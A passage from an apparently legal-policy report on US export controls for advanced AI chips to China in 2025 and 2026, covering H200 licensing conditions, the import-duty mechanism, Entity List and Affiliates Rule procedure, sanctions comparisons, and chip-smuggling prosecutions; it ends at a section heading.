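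The rule also capped exports of a chip to China at half of what the exporter had shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States. A chip made only for China would have no American shipments, so its quota would be zero. The cap therefore ruled out the kind of slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 controls, even if the chip met the limits on TPP and bandwidth. For example, Nvidia could have tried to make a weaker Blackwell chip using one of the B200's two joined pieces of silicon. That chip would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000, within both limits, but its quota would still be zero if it were sold only in China. BIS also wrote in the rule's summary that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published, but it did not repeat that condition in the regulations.

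Case-by-case review was available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments straight from the factory in Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data center in Japan, still faced a presumption of denial. A Chinese company thus had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in China than for one in Japan, which is hard to explain on security grounds alone. The 25 percent charge helps explain why the chips had to be exported from the United States.

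### What the exporter had to certify

Take an application by an American seller to send 10,000 H200s to an internet company in Shenzhen. Once its lawyer has classified the chips under 3A090.a, the seller must provide certifications and evidence on these points to get case-by-case review:

- **The product.** Its performance and power consumption, any changes since launch, and the number of units shipped to commercial customers in the United States.
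- **American supply.** The export will not delay any American customer's order for the seller's advanced chips. It also will not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports to China and Macau stay within the 50 percent cap.
- **Use.** The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and nobody on the Entity List is a party to the deal or will get remote access.
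- **The buyer's procedures.** How the buyer checks its own customers, and how it physically protects the chips.
- **Remote users.** A list of intended cloud customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- **Trained models.** If the buyer rents out the chips, it will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
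- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States will check every shipment before export.

Nvidia can count its own H200 sales, but it knows much less about what a Taiwanese factory would have made for other American customers if Nvidia had not booked the capacity. A careful lawyer would want supporting evidence from the factory before signing that certification.

For a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba, the list of remote users should include nearly every domestic customer who might use the chips, but the company may not know who those customers will be when it places the order. The lawyer has to decide how firm a customer's plans must be before the customer counts as "intended".

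A false or misleading statement to BIS violates the EAR even if the chips go where the license permits. The lawyer must therefore decide what the seller can honestly certify about facts it learns from the buyer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters about this risk. BIS expected 100 additional applications a year and used its standard estimate of 29.7 minutes per application, which hardly reflects the work an H200 application involves.

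The laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose access to case-by-case review until they find a replacement.

Nvidia's Chinese customers were able to comment on the government's conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* relays a House committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. According to the summary, Commerce shared proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia got edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call with government agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. The episode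 shows that Teter had access to officials, but it is weaker evidence of his influence because it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

### From application to decision

BIS does not decide alone. It refers applications to the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which may recommend approval, denial or conditions. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, and § 750.4 of the EAR give each stage a time limit:

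| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 |
| Defense, State and Energy review it | 30 |
| If they disagree, the Operating Committee discusses it and its BIS chair decides | 14 |
| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, votes | 11 |
| A dissenting department may appeal again | 5 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, at cabinet level, votes | 11 |
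| A dissenting department may appeal to the president | 5 |

These add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. A department that does not respond within its 30 days counts as having no objection. When the departments agree, the application does not go to the committees.

A decision can take longer than the limit suggests. The clock stops while officials check the buyer abroad, seek assurances from a foreign government or wait under a delay that the applicant has accepted. If the government misses the deadline, BIS does not have to treat the license as approved, and ECRA blocks the usual lawsuit to force a decision. Nvidia told Bloomberg that the review and licensing of its H200 sales took more than half a year, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

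*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS kept information on license applications in several classified and unclassified systems and did not give the departments that review them ready access to all of it. Officials from those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS responded that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

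The dispute over conditions matters a great deal in case-by-case review. A Defense official worried about resale can accept a sale on condition that the buyer never transfers the chips, but has more reason to oppose the sale outright if BIS might later drop that condition.

The departments would have found it difficult to oppose H200 sales altogether, because the final appeal goes to the president, who had announced them. They could more easily contest a particular buyer, the number of chips or the security terms.

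If BIS plans to refuse a license, it sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny that explains why, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can appeal a final denial within BIS. BIS can also return an application without action, for example because the file is incomplete or the sale needs no license. A license names the parties and limits the quantity, and the seller must make sure the other parties know which conditions apply to them.

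### A 25 percent charge in the form of a tariff

The government could not lawfully collect 25 percent simply by charging for the license, because ECRA prohibits BIS from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The Constitution also bars federal taxes and duties on "Articles exported from any State".

An earlier deal had raised these problems. In August 2025, the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308, to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had authority to receive such proceeds. It also reported that former officials were concerned about negotiating national security decisions in exchange for revenue.

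For the H200, the administration built the charge as an import duty:

1. The seller brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States, since only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review.
2. The laboratory tests them in the "customs territory of the United States". Companies can hold goods without paying duty in foreign trade zones, but customs law treats those zones as outside that territory, so a test there would not count.
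3. The importer pays 25 percent of the chips' value. Trump imposed this duty through Proclamation 11002, which appears in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).
4. The seller exports the chips to China. Importers can usually recover most of a duty when they export the goods again, through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

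The tariff and the export rule took effect on the same day. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says both use the same performance thresholds. The tariff proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says the tariff covers a narrow set of chips "not intended for use in the United States".

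Eastland and Ford list the government's 25 percent cut among the conditions of BIS's rule, but the rule does not require any payment. This gives the government a good answer to ECRA's ban on fees, because the importer pays the cut as a duty to customs officials instead of BIS, and owes it whether or not BIS later grants a license.

On the export tax question, the government can argue that the duty falls on an import. The proclamation relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) that this power includes charging fees on imports.

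Critics can reply that a court should look at what the charge does rather than what it is called. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution bars duties imposed on goods because of their intended exportation. The proclamation exempts nearly every chip that stays in the country, so the importer owes the duty largely because the chips will be exported. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a harbor charge on exports as a user fee, but the court struck it down because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, not the services they used.

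Section 232 poses a further difficulty. Trump found that imports of these chips threaten national security when they do not help build up the American supply chain. But an H200 bound for Shenzhen enters the United States only because BIS requires it to be exported from there, so the government would be taxing, as a security threat, an import that it requires.

The constitutional objection seems considerably stronger than the one based on ECRA, but it needs a plaintiff. The obvious one is Nvidia, which paid the duty. It could seek a refund in the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff disputes, but if it won, the administration might withdraw the licenses that the payment helped secure.

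### How many chips reached China

By July 2026, Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, Kessler told lawmakers, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under ECRA to publish license data in November (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

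Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 879,000, or 26 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Eastland and Ford report that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000, while the other three got everything they requested.

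All four companies were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies by the time Mast released the data. Only Tencent was formally on it when BIS approved the sales, apart from a brief period in February when the Pentagon added the other three and then withdrew the list. Being listed does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, which has its own definition. A seller could therefore certify that Tencent was not one, although the seller's lawyer would need to explain why the Pentagon's evidence did not change that conclusion.

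Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland.

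Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China accounted for less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the previous quarter. If an H200 cost $25,000, the October quarter's sales would amount to 96,000 chips.

This is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, carried in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sale of most of those chips, or Reuters' two unnamed sources may have been wrong about the number. The location is consistent with the export rules, because BIS has treated Hong Kong as part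 of China since 2020. A seller could therefore ship there under the January policy, but not to a Chinese company's warehouse in Singapore.

Other people told Reuters that Beijing had let in limited numbers of H200s and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If so, tens of thousands were probably in use on the mainland by late 2026. Reuters also reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite a US export ban, but those chips may not have come from licensed sales, since intermediaries were also selling H200 servers in China.

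Beijing appears to have been the main obstacle once BIS had issued the licenses. Chinese officials wanted to reduce dependence on American technology. They planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, according to a July report in *The Information* cited by CNA. They wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and keep the H200s for training. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent meanwhile ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules.

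On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Delays and staffing at BIS

An exporter may not ship while its application is pending, however long BIS takes. If the customer cannot wait, a delay loses the sale just as a denial would, but the exporter gets no explanation to respond to and no decision to appeal. The number of licensing staff at BIS therefore affects what companies can lawfully sell.

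In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained to Lutnick and Kessler about the delays. According to her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), in 2025 BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application, up from 38 in 2023, and processed 30,500 applications, 20 percent below the average for 2019 to 2023.

Warren takes the figure of 30,500 applications from BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025. She cites a Politico article and BIS's reports for 2022 and 2023 for the processing times, so the 62-day figure appears to come from Politico. Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, before Trump announced the H200 policy, so the 30,500 applications do not include the rush of requests that followed.

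An average of 62 days is within the 90-day limit, but some applications may still wait much longer. Warren refers to reports that BIS has held routine applications indefinitely. She calls the deadline statutory, although the provision she cites is a BIS regulation.

In her letter, Warren also blames the loss of roughly 20 percent of staff, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, including the Census Bureau, the National Weather Service and the patent office. BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, so it could have lost a much larger or smaller share without visibly changing the department's total. She herself asks how many people have left BIS since January 2025.

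Politico reported that Kessler may have added to the delays by holding up applications to review documents himself. An under secretary can lawfully do this, and close attention to a few sensitive sales might improve the decisions. But 30,500 applications a year is about 120 every working day. If even a small share must wait for one official, the experienced licensing officers and lawyers below him can do little to speed those applications up.

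Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. GAO found that BIS's funding had already roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS used most of its recent increases to enforce controls on Russia and to set up an office for the security of communications technology.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last examined the needs of the whole bureau in 2016. Instead, it estimated its staffing needs in its annual budget request. That makes it hard to judge how many engineers, licensing officers and lawyers the chip controls require, or whether the latest increase will shorten the wait.

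Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations to write such a plan and to consult other departments before changing license conditions. In December 2025, Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. BIS did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the H200 licenses. Its licensing staff now also have to handle applications under the remote access rule.

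## Listing a company: the Entity List, affiliates and sanctions

Under the January 2026 rule, H200 sales qualified for case-by-case review only if nobody on the Entity List was a party to the deal or would use the chips remotely. The US government could therefore shut a Chinese company out of these sales by listing it. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT, and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

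AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* cites unnamed people who said that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek, CXMT and others in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the listings. One of them said at least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

Sellers already needed a license to send AI chips to DeepSeek anywhere in the world, because its headquarters are in China. A listing usually extends the requirement to less powerful chips, ordinary servers and software, often with a presumption of denial.

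### How a proposal becomes a listing

BIS created the Entity List in 1997 to address nuclear proliferation, and BIS (2008) widened the grounds for listing. To list a company under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It cannot list Americans under this section.

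The standard for listing a company is low. American courts use similar words to describe the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street. A listing does not prove that a company committed a crime, as Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes.

BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. A department on the End-User Review Committee proposes a company. The members are Commerce, which chairs it, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury.
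2. The chair circulates the proposal. The committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.
3. A majority is enough to add a company, so the other departments can outvote Commerce.
4. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and from there up to the president, as in a dispute over a license.
5. BIS drafts the change to the list and publishes it.

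The evidence for a proposed listing can include corporate records, shipping records and classified intelligence. Lawyers help decide whether it contains facts about the company itself or only general suspicion about its industry. In DeepSeek's case, a State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced US chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The second allegation closely matches an example in § 744.11, conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, so the attempt would be enough for a listing even if DeepSeek never received a chip.

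In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models. The accusation came after the committee's reported vote. It would also be harder to match to the examples, because the alleged conduct was misusing an online service rather than obtaining a controlled item. But the examples are only illustrative, so a lawyer could still argue that such conduct harms national security.

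The committee also decides which items need a license, how BIS will review applications and whether any exceptions apply. A "footnote 4" designation extends the EAR to many foreign-made products that rely on American technology. Commerce did not apply this designation to Megaspeed when it listed the company in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes a former White House official who thought the omission made the listing almost useless against Nvidia chips manufactured in Taiwan. He seems to have overstated the problem, because the separate foreign direct product rule for AI chips already applies worldwide. The omission probably matters mainly for weaker chips.

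### Who decides whether to publish

The procedure gives the committee 30 days to vote but sets no deadline for BIS to publish the result. The procedure describes a final decision as "clearance by all member agencies to publish", which BIS could read as permission rather than an order. Another department could reply that the committee makes "all decisions" on additions, and that § 744.11 says BIS "will implement" them.

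The appeals process does not resolve this disagreement, because it exists for departments that object to a vote. If State and Defense win the vote and BIS then does nothing, they have no adverse decision to appeal and have to take the matter to the White House informally. Treasury Secretary Bessent described this problem on CNBC, saying that several departments had agreed for months to list Megaspeed, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall, *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, 2026).

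BIS did not explain to Reuters why it had stopped adding companies, saying only that it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day. People familiar with the matter said Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing.

This fits an earlier *Financial Times* report, relayed in *Tech curbs?* (Singh, 2025), that the administration had told BIS to hold back on tougher controls on China to protect trade talks and a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. BIS still listed more companies that September and October, so the instruction cannot have been a complete ban.

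According to Warren's July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, BIS added 463 entries to the Entity List in 2022 and 465 in 2023, but none after October 9, 2025. Many of the earlier entries concerned Russia's war in Ukraine, so the totals exaggerate the change in policy toward China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September, 29 in October and none in the first half of 2026.

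The gap lasted until late November 2026, when Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports. DeepSeek and CXMT were not among them.

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool. The administration could answer that China controls rare earth minerals that American chipmakers and defense companies need, and that losing access to them might do more damage than leaving a company off the list for a few months. Under Section 744.11, the government "may" list a company that meets the standard, so it has room to make that kind of judgment. But concern about China does not explain why BIS also added no companies from Russia or Iran. Warren asked whether the committee was still meeting regularly, and the loss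 of experienced staff may have contributed to the lack of new listings.

BIS can also act without a public listing by sending an individual exporter an "is informed" letter requiring a license for sales to a particular customer. BIS may therefore have restricted some of the companies privately, but such a letter binds only the exporter that receives it. One of Reuters' sources considered public listings especially important for obscure companies, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do.

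### Getting off the list

A listed company can write to the committee's chair to ask for removal or a change to its entry. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it. A department that favors removal can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where a majority decides, but the company has no right of appeal. Its lawyer therefore needs at least one department to take up the case.

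The company usually has to respond without seeing the evidence. When BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, the government said the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* quotes the academy's reply that the decision had no "factual basis". In November 2026, Alibaba called the listing of its Singapore subsidiary Apex a mistake and denied that Apex had ever diverted controlled chips.

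A denial alone is unlikely to persuade every department, so a lawyer can offer evidence that the client has ended a contract, replaced a manager or sold its stake in a military supplier. If BIS listed the company for obstructing an inspection, the first step is to let inspectors in.

Challenging a listing in court is harder still. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labor. The court found that the company was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA.

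### The Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and keep buying until BIS found and listed that one too. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to stop having to list subsidiaries one by one. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extended a listing to any foreign company in which listed companies together owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly.

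BIS illustrated the rule with four imaginary companies:

- Company A is on the Entity List. It needs a license for every item subject to the EAR, and its applications face a presumption of denial.
- Company B is also listed, but it needs a license for fewer items and gets case-by-case review.
- Company C is not listed. A owns 35 percent of it and B owns 15 percent.
- Company D is not listed either. C owns 50 percent of it.

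C falls under the rule because A's 35 percent and B's 15 percent add up to 50 percent. The strictest owner's terms apply, so sellers must treat C like A, even if A held 15 percent and B held 35. D is also covered because C owns half of it. A and B together indirectly own only a quarter of D (50 percent of 50 percent), but the rule counts C's whole stake.

If B sold one percentage point of C, the listed owners would have 49 percent, and neither C nor D would be covered automatically. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule counts ownership but not board seats or other forms of control. A company selling to either one would still have to treat the large minority stake as a red flag and look into it. A seller that knew a listed company had a stake but couldn't find out its size had to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception. Civil liability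 was strict, so BIS could penalize a mistake without showing fault.

The Affiliates Rule added less for the most advanced AI chips than for other goods, because those chips already required a license if the buyer had a Chinese parent, listed or not. The rule would have mattered more where several listed investors shared ownership and none was clearly the parent. It would also have covered weaker chips and ordinary equipment, which do not need a license merely because a buyer's parent is Chinese.

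Timura and Toussaint (2026) estimate in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the rule brought tens of thousands of additional companies under the controls on one day's notice. BIS expected only about 175 more license applications a year. Both figures could be right if most exporters would have dropped the affected customers instead of applying, or if most of those companies bought few American goods.

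### A rule in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. The United States agreed to suspend the rule, and China agreed to suspend export restrictions on rare earths, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS (2025) then suspended the rule through November 9, 2026. Timura and Toussaint, who advise exporters at the law firm Gibson Dunn, describe this as using export rules as a "diplomatic bargaining chip".

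In late September 2026, Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce through January 10, 2027. BIS had not changed the date in the regulations, so for several weeks exporters did not know whether the Affiliates Rule would return in November. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised them to prepare for its return.

BIS issued an extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension on November 5 and published it on November 9, so the suspension now also runs through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that BIS gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments on the rule.

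BIS's lawyers designed the ownership test, the treatment of mixed owners and the exclusion process, but trade negotiators determined when any of it would apply. The suspended text returns automatically if BIS takes no further action (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026), so BIS will not have to draft a new rule if the truce collapses.

Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do in the meantime. Crowell & Moring advises that the red flag for unknown ownership percentages still applies. But National Law Review (2025) says BIS suspended all the changes the rule made, which would include that red flag. The older duty to investigate suspicious circumstances applies either way, so a careful exporter will ask about ownership. If the red flag is suspended, an exporter who cannot get the exact percentage probably does not need a license for that reason alone.

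### Why chip policy rarely uses OFAC sanctions

When the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks a company, Americans must freeze and report any of its property they hold and stop nearly all dealings with it. This goes much further than restricting the company's imports. OFAC has long treated a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 percent of it, and BIS copied this test for the Affiliates Rule.

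| | Entity List | OFAC blocking |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Supplying the company with items that the listing covers | Nearly any dealing with the company or its property |
| Who has to comply | Anyone, American or foreign, who moves a covered item | Americans everywhere, and anyone acting in or through the United States |
| Assets in the United States | No effect | Frozen |
| Subsidiaries | Mostly outside the listing while the Affiliates Rule is suspended | Blocked at 50 percent ownership |

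OFAC can also penalize many foreign companies that make payments in dollars. If a Singaporean company pays a Malaysian supplier in dollars, the money will usually pass through accounts at American banks, which are not allowed to process a payment involving a blocked person. If a bank processes one anyway, the foreign company can be liable for causing the violation. In 2017, CSE TransTel, a Singaporean engineering company, agreed to pay about $12 million after sending dollar payments for Iranian projects through American banks.

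American chip policy has relied mostly on the Entity List, probably because it is narrower than blocking sanctions. Blocking a company the size of Alibaba would freeze its American assets, prevent American shareholders from selling their shares and cut off merchants who sell through its websites. An Entity List designation would restrict its supplies but still let Americans buy from it and hold its shares.

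The Entity List is also better suited to controlling hardware. A Taiwanese manufacturer could sell servers to a blocked Chinese company in a currency other than the dollar, without involving any Americans. OFAC would then have difficulty reaching the sale, although it could threaten to sanction the manufacturer. The EAR would still apply to the chips inside the servers. BIS can also rely on engineers who understand the products to help it approve harmless shipments and refuse dangerous ones.

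### What sanctions lawyers do on chip deals

Sanctions lawyers still have a good deal of chip work. Suppose an American bank is lending a Singaporean data center operator money to buy AI servers. The bank's lawyer traces the operator's owners, checks them against OFAC's and BIS's lists, and adds up the stakes of any blocked owners. The lawyer also checks which banks will handle the payments, and may require the operator to report any change of ownership during the loan.

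The effect of an ownership stake depends on which restrictions apply to the owner. If a blocked person owns 60 percent of the operator, the bank cannot make the loan without OFAC's permission. If the 60 percent owner is only on the Entity List, the loan may be lawful, and the operator can still receive many ordinary American goods while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, though the AI servers may need a license under other provisions. Some people whom OFAC has blocked also face license requirements under the EAR, so an OFAC license for the payment does not necessarily authorize the shipment.

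BIS expected companies' experience with OFAC's ownership test to help them comply with BIS's own test. Crowell & Moring tells clients to update their screening, ownership checks, end-user certificates and contracts before the suspension ends.

### Between American and Chinese law

A company that complies with American restrictions can be sued in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organizations from carrying out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies. A Chinese company harmed by a violation can seek damages in a Chinese court.

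A German server manufacturer with a factory in Suzhou could find that one of its Chinese customers has just been added to the Entity List. The manufacturer would risk a penalty from BIS if it kept delivering servers with American chips to that customer, but the customer may sue if the deliveries stop.

A lawyer can often reduce this risk but not remove it. The lawyer first finds out which products the EAR cover, so that the manufacturer can keep supplying the rest. A contract clause that makes delivery conditional on export licenses gives the manufacturer a better defense. Applying for an American license also helps, even if BIS will probably refuse, because the manufacturer can then show that it tried to perform the contract. American lawyers will need Chinese counsel to judge how a Chinese court would treat these arguments.

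If the manufacturer stops selling ordinary goods to an unlisted subsidiary while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because the rule might return in January, it cannot claim that American law required it to stop. It is safer to research the subsidiary's owners now and refuse sales only once a restriction applies, unless there are other warning signs.

China also lists foreign companies. In April 2025, it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities and placed 11 on its list of "untrustworthy" entities. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that Beijing extended the suspension of both measures for two months from November 10, 2026. Exporters must still apply for permission to send dual-use goods to the 16. The entities Libnanews names, including Sierra Nevada Corporation and the drone maker Edge Autonomous, are not chipmakers, so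 these lists affect AI chips less directly than the restrictions on rare earths.

The American and Chinese suspensions expire at about the same time in January 2027. A supply contract that runs past then needs terms for what happens if either government lets its restrictions return, including who bears the cost of a shipment that can no longer be legally exported.

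## Prosecuting chip smuggling

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the California server maker Super Micro Computer and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but no court has convicted Liaw or Chang.

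### Super Micro's servers

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false documents so that the manufacturer would approve the sales.
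3. The manufacturer, which had assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The manufacturer's compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025. The real servers were gone by then, so the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that Sun sent photos and videos to one auditor, who was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

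Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers. Sun also allegedly lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a value for the servers sent to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth were shipped. Headlines often report the total purchases as the amount smuggled.

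On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to the three original conspiracy charges (violating export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States) and to a fourth count involving obstruction of justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). A small business site reports that Liaw's trial has been moved from November to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might produce evidence for his defense (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

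### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in Houston had announced a smaller set of cases, Operation Gatekeeper, on December 8, 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and to filing false export information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

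Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China. He told Lenovo that his first purchase, 60 boards of H100s for $10.8 million, was for an American user. The boards went from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong, and the real buyer was in Shenzhen. He then ordered 300 more boards, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first 32 in Atlanta in February 2025. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and the court papers do not suggest that it took part.

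Hsu then turned to warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company, allegedly had workers there cover Nvidia's labels with the name of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Shipping papers described the goods as "adapters".

After a tip in May 2025, BIS sent an undercover agent to a warehouse in New Jersey. BIS special agent Tyler Fox describes what followed in a sworn statement against another defendant, Benlin Yuan (Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*). The smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips and offered him $1 million to return them. Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly arranged for six people to inspect the goods first. Someone wired the money to an account the government had set up, and BIS kept about $30.3 million worth of equipment.

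Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. The complaint against Yuan had to show only probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that he committed a crime. At trial, prosecutors must prove every element of each charge beyond a reasonable doubt.

### What prosecutors must prove

For a typical smuggling charge under ECRA, prosecutors must prove that the item was controlled, that the export needed a license and had none, and that the defendant acted willfully.

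#### A controlled item

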